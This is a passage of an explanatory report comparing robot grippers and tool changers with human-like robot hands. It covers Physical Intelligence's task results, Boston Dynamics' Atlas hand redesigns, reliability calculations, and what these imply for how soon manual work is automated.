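| Peel an orange | Strong and precise fingertips | Done only with a metal tool |
| Hang up a dress shirt | A strong, dexterous hand that fits in a sleeve | Not attempted |

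Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing. Apparently the robot can instead use its wrist cameras to judge roughly how hard it is pressing, because they are close enough to show the rubber on its fingers bending and the bread giving way under the knife.

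### Which failures came from the gripper?

The shirt is the clearest case of a gripper with the wrong shape. Physical Intelligence didn't try to hang it up because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Fifteen years earlier, Mason and colleagues had described the general problem that large surfaces hold objects well but don't fit easily between them, while thin fingers fit easily but hold less well. The company expected to fix the width in its next version of the gripper. A narrower gripper would still have only two fingers, and a bulky five-fingered hand could get stuck in the sleeve just as easily.

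The company also judged that its gripper's jaws were the wrong shape to peel an orange by themselves, however good the policy, but they could hold a tool that did. A Chinese company, Xingdong Era, later peeled an orange without tools and 35% faster, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). This shows that a robot can peel an orange without tools, but not that two flat jaws can.

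Physical Intelligence's robot only partly succeeded at Holson's key task. In the original task, the keys are dropped into the robot's hand, and it has to find the right one and line it up without putting them down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table and used its grippers to turn it round. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which announces a second round of tasks, Holson still offers the medal to a robot that does this with one hand. A plain gripper can't turn a key round without help from something else, so the one-handed version depends on the shape of the hand. The difference would matter to the robot's owner only when its other arm was busy, perhaps carrying the shopping.

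The company says the gripper's shape made the sock task harder but didn't prevent it. It dealt with the difficulty by using about eight hours of demonstrations. A narrower or more flexible hand might have needed fewer.

Most of the other failures came from how the robot was controlled. If a gripper sometimes spreads peanut butter successfully, its shape allows the task, so the failures must be due to how the robot used the gripper or what it could sense. The company also took a second model, which had learned from pictures and text but never from robots, and trained it on the same demonstrations. With identical grippers, this model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. Earlier robot training therefore accounted for the whole difference between 0% and 52%.

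The shape of the hand does, however, affect how precise the control must be. A hand that wraps around a knife can tolerate a more imprecise approach than two flat pads can, so a better hand might have raised the success rate with the same policy. Nobody has run that comparison on Holson's tasks. The later results suggest that training can close much of the gap anyway, since π0.7 nearly matched specialised policies on several of these tasks, including the sandwich and the self-closing door, without extra training for them.

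Pushing open a self-closing door with a lever handle also had no winner when Holson announced the second round. This isn't evidence against grippers, because Physical Intelligence's robot had already pulled such a door open and gone through it, which Holson considers harder.

The new tasks include hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and putting a cover on a duvet. Two grippers could probably handle the book and the duvet, with one holding and the other turning or pulling. Hammering depends more on a strong grip than on separate fingers. Throwing a yo-yo is the task most likely to depend on the shape of a hand, because the yo-yo rolls off the fingers with a flick of the wrist, but few jobs require it. Holson also wants robots to sort five playing cards while hiding them from an opponent. Two grippers might manage this slowly if one can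 hold the cards in a fan.

### How a tool changer works

A gripper can gain an ability it lacks by holding a tool, such as a metal tool for peeling an orange. A tool changer holds the tool more securely by attaching it to the arm in place of the gripper. Mason and colleagues quote the designers of an early dexterous hand, who asked in the 1980s whether an engineer would prefer one hand with N degrees of freedom or N grippers with one each. A tool changer makes the second option practical on a single arm.

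One half of the coupling stays on the end of the arm, and each tool has a copy of the other half. The tools sit in a rack, each in a known position. The arm lowers its half onto the required tool, and tapered pins align the two halves. In a common design, compressed air then drives a piston that pushes a ring of steel balls outwards into a groove in the tool's half, which pulls the halves tightly together. The mechanism stays locked if the air supply fails, so the arm doesn't drop the tool.

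The same movement connects the tool's air, power and data lines. Air channels meet at rubber seals, so the robot can operate a suction cup or an air-driven gripper. Spring-loaded pins press against metal pads to carry electrical power and data, so the robot can run a screwdriver's motor and measure how tightly it has driven the screw. A sensor confirms that the coupling has locked before the arm lifts the tool away.

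Locking takes a second or less, but a complete change may take about ten seconds, mostly because the arm has to move to the rack, line up carefully and come back. An automatic coupling for a small arm typically costs from several hundred to a few thousand dollars, and each tool also needs its own half of the coupling. Car factories use tool changers so that one arm can carry a body panel with a gripper and then weld it, and machine shops use them to switch between loading and finishing parts.

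### When changing tools pays

Whether ten seconds matters depends on how long the robot works before it has to change again.

| Work between changes | Share of total time spent changing |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 67% |
| 30 seconds | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 3% |
| 1 hour | 0.3% |

If every 30-second task needs a tool change, the robot finishes 90 tasks an hour instead of 120. It can avoid most of this loss by grouping tasks that use the same tool. Twenty 30-second tasks take ten minutes, and one tool change adds less than 2% to that time.

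A special tool is worth attaching if it saves more time than the change takes. Let g be the time a task takes with the gripper already on the arm, s the time with the special tool, n the number of tasks in a row, and c the time spent changing. Changing saves time when

n × (g − s) > c.

Suppose a powered screwdriver does a task in 30 seconds, and a gripper holding an ordinary screwdriver does it in 35. If changing tools takes ten seconds, the robot has to do at least three of these tasks in a row to save time, or at least five if it must also change back afterwards. For an hour-long task, the special tool has to be only slightly more than ten seconds faster.

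By the same numbers, a human-like hand that never needs changing can take up to 40 seconds over the 30-second task and still keep pace with a robot that changes tools each time. Over an hour's work with one tool, the hand can be at most ten seconds slower if it is to keep pace. The less often the work requires a different tool, the more it therefore favours the tool changer over the hand.

Tool changing is slow for jobs that need many tools, such as putting up a shelf bracket. The fitter measures, marks the wall, drills, pushes in a plug, taps it flush and drives the screw, often going back to an earlier tool. If each tool is in use for ten seconds and each change takes ten seconds, a robot spends as long changing tools as using them. A person swaps tools in a second or two. The robot could work with one arm while the other changes tools, or it could pick up ordinary tools with a gripper,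 as Physical Intelligence's robot picks up a knife. Using a gripper avoids the trip to the coupling rack but gives a weaker hold.

An arm must also let go of what it is holding before it can change tools, so one holding a pipe in place can't exchange its gripper for a wrench until something else takes the pipe. Some tasks need two functions in the same place at the same time, such as steadying a small screw with the fingertips while starting to turn it. A designer can combine both functions in one tool, as in screwdrivers that grip the screw, but someone has to foresee the need. The robot must also carry its tool rack or return to it, which is easy at a workbench but awkward on a ladder.

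### From many tasks to any task

Even if every task can be done by some simple device, a robot might not be carrying the one it needs for its next task. A tool changer reduces this problem by letting a robot carry a dozen devices, but it doesn't help when a task needs a device that isn't on the rack. In a factory, where the work is known in advance, the owner can check that the rack is complete, but nobody can check this for a stranger's house, where the tasks aren't known in advance.

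The robot's training is similarly limited. Physical Intelligence tuned its model separately for each of Holson's tasks, using up to nine hours of demonstrations for most of them. At nine hours each, a thousand tasks would take 9,000 hours. π0.7 is a large improvement because one policy covers many tasks and can attempt new ones, but it succeeds less often on the new ones. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a demonstrated skill fail, and estimates that each step towards wider use takes about ten times as much data. A robot with five-fingered hands would have the same training problem.

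Doing many tasks in succession is also harder than doing each of them once. A robot that succeeds at 90% of tasks has only a 12% chance of finishing a morning's housework of 20 tasks without a failure. At 99% per task, the chance is 82%. A robot that notices a failure and tries again, like the one with the markers, can do much better, but trying again can't fix a broken egg or a torn shirt.

The results with grippers are strong evidence that a robot can do a large share of household and workshop tasks without a human-like hand, and that better training will increase that share. They don't show that it can do every task. The gripper in Holson's contest couldn't do the shirt sleeve task, though a thinner one might. Mason and colleagues doubt that any hand could do every task, since even people need many different tools. A robot with a gripper and a rack of attachments should therefore be compared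 with a person who has a toolbox. The person's main advantage is being able to pick up a tool that nobody chose in advance and start using it within a second or two.

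## What does a more human-like hand cost, and what have robot makers chosen?

A robot that could use an unfamiliar tool at once would be worth paying extra for, but more complex hands have drawbacks besides their price. Each added joint leaves less room and strength for the others and is another part that can break. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article of the same name, in which Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". He says that designers always give something up, and that many current hands give up reliability and ease of manufacture.

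### Strength, size and the number of joints

Paxton traces much of the difficulty to gearing. A motor small enough to fit inside a finger turns fast but with little force, so gears have to reduce its speed and multiply its twisting force. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times its twisting force.

The gears also carry motion from the joint back to the motor. When a fingertip hits a table, the impact has to spin the motor a hundred times as fast as the joint moves. The motor's resistance to being spun is multiplied at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, in this case 10,000, and the gear teeth bear the load. A motor ten times as strong would need a ratio of only 10 to 1, which would cut the multiplier to 100, but its moving parts would be heavier and it wouldn't fit in the finger.

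Some makers put small, highly geared motors in the joints anyway and program the hand to give way when something pushes it. Others move the motors into the palm or forearm and pull the joints with tendons, much as human forearm muscles do. Tendons keep the fingers slim and light, but they stretch and wear, and the motors still take up space in the palm or forearm.

Two Chinese hands in Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) show how motor placement affects the specifications. The Linker Hand O30 has a drive unit at each of its 20 joints, weighs 740 g and has a rated load of 30 kg. The Pantheon Hand 20 weighs 290 g and grips with 500 newtons of force, but its motors are separate from the hand, so the 290 g presumably excludes them.

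Prices vary even more than designs do. The table gives approximate prices for one hand from *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Price |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 15 driven, 5 passive | $600 |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | $1,500 |
| LEAP v2 | 8 driven | $2,000 |
| LEAP v2 Advanced | 22 | $3,000 |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 driven | Over $50,000 |

An industrial electric parallel-jaw gripper typically costs a few thousand dollars, more than some of these hands. But CRAFT and LEAP are research designs that users can build themselves, and their prices leave out most of the labour, testing and support that a factory would pay for.

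The two commercial hands in the table make a fairer comparison. The Sharpa Wave has less than four times as many degrees of freedom as the Linkerbot O6 but costs over 30 times as much. It also has about 1,000 touch-sensing points on each fingertip, so the extra joints account for only part of the price difference. A maker could probably add a finger to a cheap hand for a few hundred dollars. The expensive part is fitting 22 strong joints and dense touch sensing into a human-sized hand.

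### How often would a hand break?

Over a few years, repairs could cost more than the hand. A simple calculation shows how the number of actuators matters. Suppose that each actuator runs for T hours on average before it fails, that failures are random and independent, that any failure stops the hand, and that nothing else ever breaks. A hand with n actuators then runs for an average of

T ÷ n

hours between failures. The table uses 20,000 hours for T, which is an invented figure, and assumes that a robot with two such hands works 4,000 hours a year, or about two shifts a day.

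| Actuators in each hand | Example | Hours between failures, one hand | Failures a year, both hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel-jaw gripper | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| 7 | Atlas hand, 2025 | 2,860 | 2.8 |
| 13 | Atlas hand, 2026 | 1,540 | 5.2 |
| 22 | Sharpa Wave | 910 | 8.8 |

For the 13-actuator hand to match the gripper, each of its actuators would have to last 260,000 hours on average, or about 30 years of continuous running.

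Published lifetimes are hard to compare with this because makers tend to count cycles instead of hours. The robot company 1X says it has run its Neo humanoid's hands through millions of test cycles and that the wrist joints have passed two million cycles under load (Koetsier, *Neo’s amazing new hands*). At one cycle every ten seconds, two million cycles take about 5,600 hours. That is well short of 20,000 hours, though the joints may have kept going. The figure also covers only the wrist, and the finger joints are smaller and more numerous.

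The calculation probably exaggerates the disadvantage of complex hands. A gripper's single motor does all the work, while some of a hand's joints may hardly move in a given task and so wear more slowly. A hand can also keep working after a joint fails, if that joint doesn't get in the way. If the 13-actuator hand could do its job with any one actuator broken, it would run for about 3,200 hours before a second failure stopped it, which is longer than the 7-actuator hand runs before its first failure.

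Good design can also make a hand with many parts durable. Shadow Robot, the London company behind the Shadow Dexterous Hand, worked with Google DeepMind on a less human-looking hand whose main purpose was to survive the knocks of machine-learning experiments. Each of its fingers has four joints and five motors, according to New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand can take a beating*.

How quickly a hand can be repaired may matter as much as how often it breaks. If a technician can replace a failed joint in half an hour, 5.2 failures a year put the hand out of use for less than three hours. If the hand has to go back to its maker for two weeks each time and the owner has no spare, the robot is without it for more than ten weeks. The owner of a very cheap hand can avoid the wait by replacing the whole hand. With 15 motors in each hand, a robot would need about six new CRAFT hands a year by this calculation.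 They would cost $3,600 in total, though fitting and calibrating them might well cost more than that.

### Have jointed fingers lasted in industry?

Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers robust, strong or long-lived enough for real industrial work. He added that no human-like robot hand had inspired a design in real-world use.

The second statement goes too far if it includes prostheses, since people already wear motorised five-fingered hands every day. But these hands work under much lighter loads than a factory robot's, and Paxton says even the toughest of them are less reliable than human hands.

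Recent evidence on strength counts against Brooks. Boston Dynamics says the latest hand on its Atlas humanoid can carry more than 45 kg, and Linker rates its hand for 30 kg in industrial settings. These are the makers' figures, but they cover most of what a worker lifts with one hand.

Brooks's point about lifetime still stands. According to Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage*, Atlas's first industrial deployments are planned for a Georgia car plant owned by Hyundai, Boston Dynamics' majority owner. At the same plant, Boston Dynamics has opened a centre that imitates Hyundai's production conditions so that Atlas can collect data and train, according to 김 (2026), in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*. Training there is useful, but it isn't equivalent to years of production work. Boston Dynamics unveiled the current hand only on 1 October 2026. Even if it had run day and night since then, it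 would have logged about 1,500 hours by early December.

Others in the industry still describe the problem much as Brooks did. In Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says the barrier is "production-grade reliability at scale" and that more dexterous hands are harder to make robust. The IEEE Spectrum article that Lee quotes says a hand that packs everything into human size will be very fragile, very expensive or both, and that for now such hands are good only for research and demonstrations.

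### How Atlas went from two fingers to four

Boston Dynamics has changed its hand designs several times and has explained some of its reasons. Popular Science's *Boston Dynamics’s bipedal robots can throw heavy objects now* describes Atlas's 2023 claws, which had one fixed and one moving finger and were designed for heavy lifting. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Tries Out Inventory Work, Gets Better At Lifting*, reported that the claw seemed to squeeze everything at full strength and had wrecked a wooden plank. The claw's replacement had three long fingers that could bend in both directions.

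The number of fingers didn't rise steadily after that. Laughing Squid's *How the Gripper ‘Hand’ on the Boston Dynamics Atlas Humanoid Robot* describes a later gripper, the GR1, with two fingers that were good for light lifting. Its successor, the GR2, added an opposable thumb. Popular Science reports that the first version tended to fail with extended use, which was another reason for the redesign.

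The GR2, which the company presented in October 2025, had seven actuators. Each of its three fingers had two, and the thumb had one more to swing it across the palm. Karl Price, one of its designers, said three was the fewest fingers that could do very complex tasks. Rodriguez said unnecessary fingers would make the hand less reliable, more expensive and slower to develop.

Another reason, Price says in Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*, is that the hand has to handle heavy car parts and not break if the robot bangs it on a table or falls on it. He says three fingers gave Atlas a lot of flexibility with few points of failure, but that the gripper "could definitely look different in the future".

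In January 2026, the production version of Atlas appeared with a different, more conventional three-fingered hand, according to RoboHorizon's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Got New Hands and We Have So Many Questions* (2026). In October, Boston Dynamics presented a hand with a thumb and three other fingers and 13 degrees of freedom, each with its own actuator. The company said it had designed the earlier seven-actuator hands to grasp objects and the new one to manipulate them, according to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026).

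The company says the new hand can hold and operate drills, grinders, nail guns and welding torches. In its video, Atlas fits a bit into a drill, grips the handle, presses the button and bores into wood. It also threads a nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, spins a drumstick and moves two golf balls around in one hand. The video doesn't show how often the hand succeeds at these tasks.

Boston Dynamics put three of the six added actuators in the new finger and used the other three to give one more joint to the thumb and to each of the two existing fingers. Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that the fingers can now spread much further apart than a person's. Adding these joints fits Liconti and colleagues' experiment with locked joints, in which sideways movement made more difference to manipulation than to grasping.

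The new hand is about as big as a large human hand, and its makers reduced the squeezing force slightly because earlier versions had more than necessary, according to Губайловский, in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*. All 13 actuators are identical, sealed units, and no cables run through the joints, where repeated bending would wear them out. A single spare part therefore fits every joint. Using one type of actuator probably also makes some joints bulkier than they need to be, since the joint with the lightest work gets the same unit as the one with the heaviest.

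### Why Atlas has no little finger

Rodriguez says the team considered many layouts, including different numbers of thumbs, using simulations and 3D-printed models. To test going without a little finger, staff also fastened theirs to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. The team concluded that a fifth finger wasn't worth three more actuators.

The trial was a sensible, simple check of whether people miss moving the little finger separately. Its result agrees with Montagnani and colleagues' splint tests, where taping all four fingers together made little difference. But the trial didn't show what happens when a hand is built without a little finger. A little finger strapped to its neighbour still widens the grip and adds strength and feeling, as the taped fingers did in the splint tests. The staff could also use the rest of their bodies to compensate, and an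 engineer's day may include little of the work Atlas is meant to do.

Zack Jackowski, the company's chief technology officer, says that a little finger offers no decisive advantage and would add cost, bulk and risk of breakdown. By the calculation above, three more actuators would shorten the average time between failures from 1,540 hours to 1,250, which means 23% more failures. The company could reasonably have accepted that loss of reliability if the little finger had made Atlas much better at using tools. The decision is therefore better evidence that the engineers expected little benefit from the finger than that its drawbacks were severe.

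Their estimate could change as software improves. According to Koetsier's interview with Rodriguez, *Boston Dynamics*, AI is now the main bottleneck for humanoids, and simpler hardware is important for reliability, cost and mass production. A company that can't yet make full use of 13 actuators has little reason to buy 16. Once its policies can control every finger well, it might value a fifth finger more, as it came to value a fourth.

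### Makers that chose five fingers

Tesla, Figure and 1X have all chosen five-fingered hands. Their reasons include compatibility with human tools, the supply of human video and, to a large extent, where they want to sell robots. Figure wants its Figure 03 robot to wash dishes, water plants and hand people glasses of water at home. Its hands have soft fingertips, a camera in each palm and touch sensors that can detect a force of about three grams. Boston Dynamics, which chose three fingers, designed its hand for sorting, packing and handling parts in factories.

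These features help a robot handle a wine glass, but they don't depend on the number of fingers. Atlas also has touch sensors across its fingertips and palm, and its 2025 hand had palm cameras too. Waterproofing, one of the more practical features of 1X's hand, doesn't depend on the number of fingers either. Koetsier reports that 1X has sealed the hand to the IP68 standard, so the robot can wash its hands after preparing food. Each additional joint makes a hand harder to seal, though, because it gives water another place to get in.

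These hands have been difficult to build. Musk has estimated that the hand takes roughly half of Optimus's electromechanical engineering. Tesla has since moved the hand's motors to the forearm in its third-generation robot, according to Dezeen. Dezeen also reports that Tesla and 1X are both working on ways to manufacture hands, which can be costly. The motors have more room in the forearm, but the wrist now has to bend and turn without disturbing whatever carries their force to the fingers. Redesigning the hand also means redoing the tooling and durability tests, however many fingers it has.

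Many Chinese companies sell hands to other robot makers. More than 20 of them exhibited at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Several of their hands had 20 to 22 degrees of freedom, about as many as a human hand by Gasgoo's count, and one had 38. Visitors at the stands asked how many degrees of freedom a hand had, whether it could sense touch and what it cost.

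During the conference, the company Future Human Intelligence announced a hand with 47 "degrees of mobility". According to the same report, it has 42 independent degrees of freedom but only 21 actuators. Those actuators could drive 42 movements independently only if each contained two motors. If they do, the hand has about twice as many independent movements as a human hand, which is more than the mechanics of holding or turning an object require.

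### What the makers' choices show

Humanoid makers have commercial reasons to choose five fingers, so their choice is weaker evidence for the design than if it had come from careful testing alone. They are raising money on the promise of a robot that can take over a person's job, and a human-like hand makes that promise easy to show in a photograph. A hand with two jaws, or even four fingers, prompts people to ask what the robot can't do. Suppliers also have an incentive to add joints, because buyers at a trade show can easily compare joint counts but not how long the hands last. Paxton notes that Linkerbot, known mostly for its hands, was seeking a valuation of $6 billion.

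The number of companies choosing five-fingered hands is weaker evidence that robots need them than it seems, because the companies influence one another and face similar pressures. They face similar expectations from investors, learn from one another's demonstrations and can buy similar parts. Twenty suppliers may offer five-fingered hands because of a few early decisions and a lot of demand for hands that look human.

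Boston Dynamics also has an interest in publicity. It is known for tough, unusual machines, and a hand with no little finger fits that image and drew headlines. But the Hyundai group, its majority owner, is also its first factory customer, and will pay for both the hands and the production time lost when they fail. This gives Boston Dynamics a stronger reason than most robot makers to take breakdowns into account. It also makes the company's choice a better guide to car factories than to homes, where loads are lighter, objects are more varied and a robot may work only a few hours a day.

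Choices that go against a company's earlier publicity are more informative. Boston Dynamics publicly defended three fingers, then added a fourth within a year, which is good evidence that its engineers found three too limiting for the tool work they wanted. The change wasn't a complete surprise, because Rodriguez had said in 2025 that the demands on the gripper were pushing the company towards more human-like designs. Shadow Robot, known for its human-like hands, moved to a less human-looking one when its priority became surviving rough use.

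## What does the choice of hand imply for how soon physical work is automated?

A company can automate manual work by drop-in replacement or by redesigning the work. Drop-in replacement, which Brooks says humanoid makers promise, requires the robot to do everything the person did. Redesigning the work means regrouping tasks, changing some tools, giving robots the tasks that suit them and leaving the rest to people. BMW Group, which is testing humanoids in a car plant, calls them a "value-adding complement to existing automation", which is closer to redesigning the work.

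### One missing skill can hold up a whole job

Suppose a job has ten kinds of task, and a robot has a 90% chance of being able to do each kind, independently of the others. The chance that it can do the whole job is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the chance for each kind of task rises to 99%, the chance for the whole job rises to about 90%. These are the chances that the robot can do the tasks at all, not measures of how often it makes mistakes.

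Now suppose that a better hand is what raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99.

| | With a gripper | With a better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Whole jobs the robot can take over | 35% | 90% |
| Kinds of task the robot can do | 90% | 99% |

With the better hand, a company that wants drop-in replacement can automate more than two and a half times as many jobs. If the company is willing to redesign the work, the better hand adds only a tenth more tasks, so there is much less reason to wait for it.

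Redesigning the work doesn't always save 90% of the labour, though. If ten people on a production line each do the same ten kinds of task, and robots can do nine of them, one person could do the tenth for the whole line. But if the ten people work in different houses, one person can't be in every house when needed. People also have to restart robots that get stuck.

Real tasks aren't independent, either. A gripper that can't pull a drill's trigger will probably have trouble with a spray bottle too, so failures tend to cluster in the same jobs. Suppose the probability is 0.98 for each kind of task in four jobs out of five, and 0.58 in the fifth. The average is still 0.9, but the robot can take over about 65% of jobs instead of 35%.

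A robot could also do 90% of tasks and still be unable to take over a single job, if every job has nine kinds of task it can do and one it can't. Fine finger work may be spread across jobs in this way, since nearly every worker does some of it, but nobody knows how many jobs include a part that a gripper can't do.

### What a human-like hand adds to the wait

If grippers are good enough for most manual work, the pace of automation depends on how soon control policies can handle varied tasks, and on how reliable robots are and how much they cost. If the work requires human-like hands, makers also have to build hands that last, give them a useful sense of touch, and produce them in large numbers.

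These extra requirements don't necessarily cause a delay, because companies can work on all of them at once. If good enough control policies arrived in 2033 and durable hands in 2030, needing the hands would cause no delay. If the policies arrived in 2028 instead, waiting for the hands would add two years. The faster AI improves, the more likely hardware is to hold robots back.

The requirements also affect one another. Tesla's cars collect data as they drive, but it has no fleet of working robots to do the same. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks. If the hands wear out quickly, the robots will practise less and their control policy will improve more slowly.

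Drop-in replacement also requires a robot that is safe beside people, whatever kind of hand it has, whereas a company that redesigns the work can keep the robot behind a fence. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot in case it falls. Doubling a robot's dimensions makes it about eight times as heavy, and it falls with correspondingly more energy, so a full-size humanoid can be dangerous even if small ones seem safe. In a comment under the essay, someone writing for Agility Robotics called 24 months a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that can safely leave its fenced area, which would mean late 2027.

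### How many humanoids are working?

Sales are a poor guide to how much work humanoids do. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC puts China's shipments at over 19,000, or 77.9% of the total (TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026)), which implies about 24,000 worldwide. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese count more than twice IDC's. The counts differ presumably because the sources define "humanoid" differently.

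Alex Zhou, who founded the hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand at most are doing useful work. Most of the others are for entertainment. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), which includes this estimate, also reports that Agility Robotics, the maker of the Digit humanoid, earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Agility had three robots at its flagship customer.

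Digit, Agility's humanoid robot, lifts plastic boxes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. It has moved more than 100,000 boxes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The work has been redesigned so that other machines bring the boxes and take them away. Lifting a box by its sides or rim doesn't require separate fingers, so Agility's slow growth can't be due to a shortage of human-like hands.

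Cost may be part of the explanation. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a buyer connected with the company. That is $300,000 per robot, though the price may include software and service. If a robot at that price did the work of two people who each cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure), it would take three years to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

### Figure's robots at BMW

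Figure's Figure 02 robots have five-fingered hands, but their job at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, was to pick up sheet-metal parts and place them on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. The targets were to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, with over 99% of cycles correct in each shift and no human intervention. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure didn't share data on how well the robots met them.

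At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles. Spread over 1,250 hours, that is roughly 150 seconds per cycle, so the robots averaged a little over half the target rate. They may have worked faster than this average suggests, because much of that time may have gone to waiting for the production line or running tests. The deployment was also small, since one robot working ten-hour weekday shifts would log 1,250 hours in about six months.

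The forearm failed most often. Figure blames the tight space, the heat and the wrist's three degrees of freedom, and has removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the next model. This is some evidence that dexterous limbs are a weak point even in simple work. But the redesign was to the wrist, not the fingers, and a gripper on the same wrist could have had the same trouble.

The newer Figure 03 has a more varied task at the plant, picking mixed parts out of containers and sorting them into a trolley. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration" and argues that fixed automation couldn't do the job, because the parts never lie in quite the same place and the robot has to pull a heavy cart. That is a good argument for vision, mobility and a flexible policy, but not for five fingers. According to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are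 Still Faster* (2026), Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, said in August 2026 that the robots are "still slower than humans".

Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that Figure 03 works for four or five hours before it has to charge and another robot takes over. Keeping one station running all day can therefore take two robots and four hands, which makes expensive hands harder to justify. BMW has given no target for how many robots it might use.

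### Faster than people at one station

Some robots in China already work faster than people at a single task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, a robot that cuts screw threads into holes in seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part, and the robot took as little as 12.9. At that speed, it could finish about 40% more parts an hour. In a trial at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. An error-free run of that length is still consistent with a true failure rate of about one in 760, or three failures a shift.

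The company Aitu is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing, which is harder because fabric is soft and slippery. The robots succeed 97% of the time with one type of fabric and product. At that rate, a robot that separated a piece every 20 seconds would fail five or six times an hour, and someone would have to deal with any failure it couldn't correct itself. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots do individual processes well but can't run an entire production flow without people.

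Makers choose these jobs because robots can do them. Yicai's *具身智能迎来落地关键期* (2026) reports that UBTech, a Chinese company that sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, surveyed nearly 1,000 businesses before choosing machine loading, sorting, and box stacking. Jiao Jichao, a vice president at UBTech, expects a robot's output over a full shift to gradually approach a worker's because robots don't tire. He also says that nobody has yet deployed reliable, fully autonomous, long-running robots at scale.

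The main limits on the work humanoids do now are speed, reliability, cost and the range of situations their policies can handle. The need for human-like hands may still be the main limit on the jobs that makers have avoided. Current deployments can't settle this because humanoids are hardly ever used commercially for tasks such as operating an ordinary drill.

GM is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, an option for carmakers that don't need a whole humanoid. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler automation does many repetitive jobs for less.

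### Where hands already hold up production

Tesla is the clearest case of a company delayed by its robot's hands. Musk told investors in October 2026 that Optimus still needs better AI, a more settled design and parts that don't wear out after a month. When an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest. Musk agreed and called it the main issue, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also withstand constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

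*Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Tesla is also developing a touch-sensitive glove that workers can replace quickly, instead of building the sensors into the hand. If it works, the glove would let Tesla replace the part that wears fastest without replacing the hand. Better hands wouldn't fix the robots' slow learning, though. Tangermann adds that they can take days to learn basic tasks, even with hundreds of thousands of hours of training data.

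The table compares Tesla's targets, as Tangermann and Lambert report them, with what had happened by late 2026.

| When Tesla set the target | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least 1,000 robots working in its factories in 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, many doing useful things | Missed |
| For the end of 2026 | More than 1,000 robots a week | Several hundred a week in August, mostly for testing and data collection |
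| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk repeated the late-2027 date in December but didn't say how many robots Tesla would build, Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, Tesla left Optimus's production capacity blank in its quarterly report, and Musk has told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

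Tesla's record is a reason to add a year or two to its dates, but production grew about tenfold within a few months in 2026, so the dates shouldn't be dismissed.

### Forecasts and the people who make them

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called general-purpose humanoids a "few-years-away problem", not a five-years-away one. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years off. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes both. Taken literally, the forecasts mean before March 2030 for Huang and after September 2035 for Brooks.

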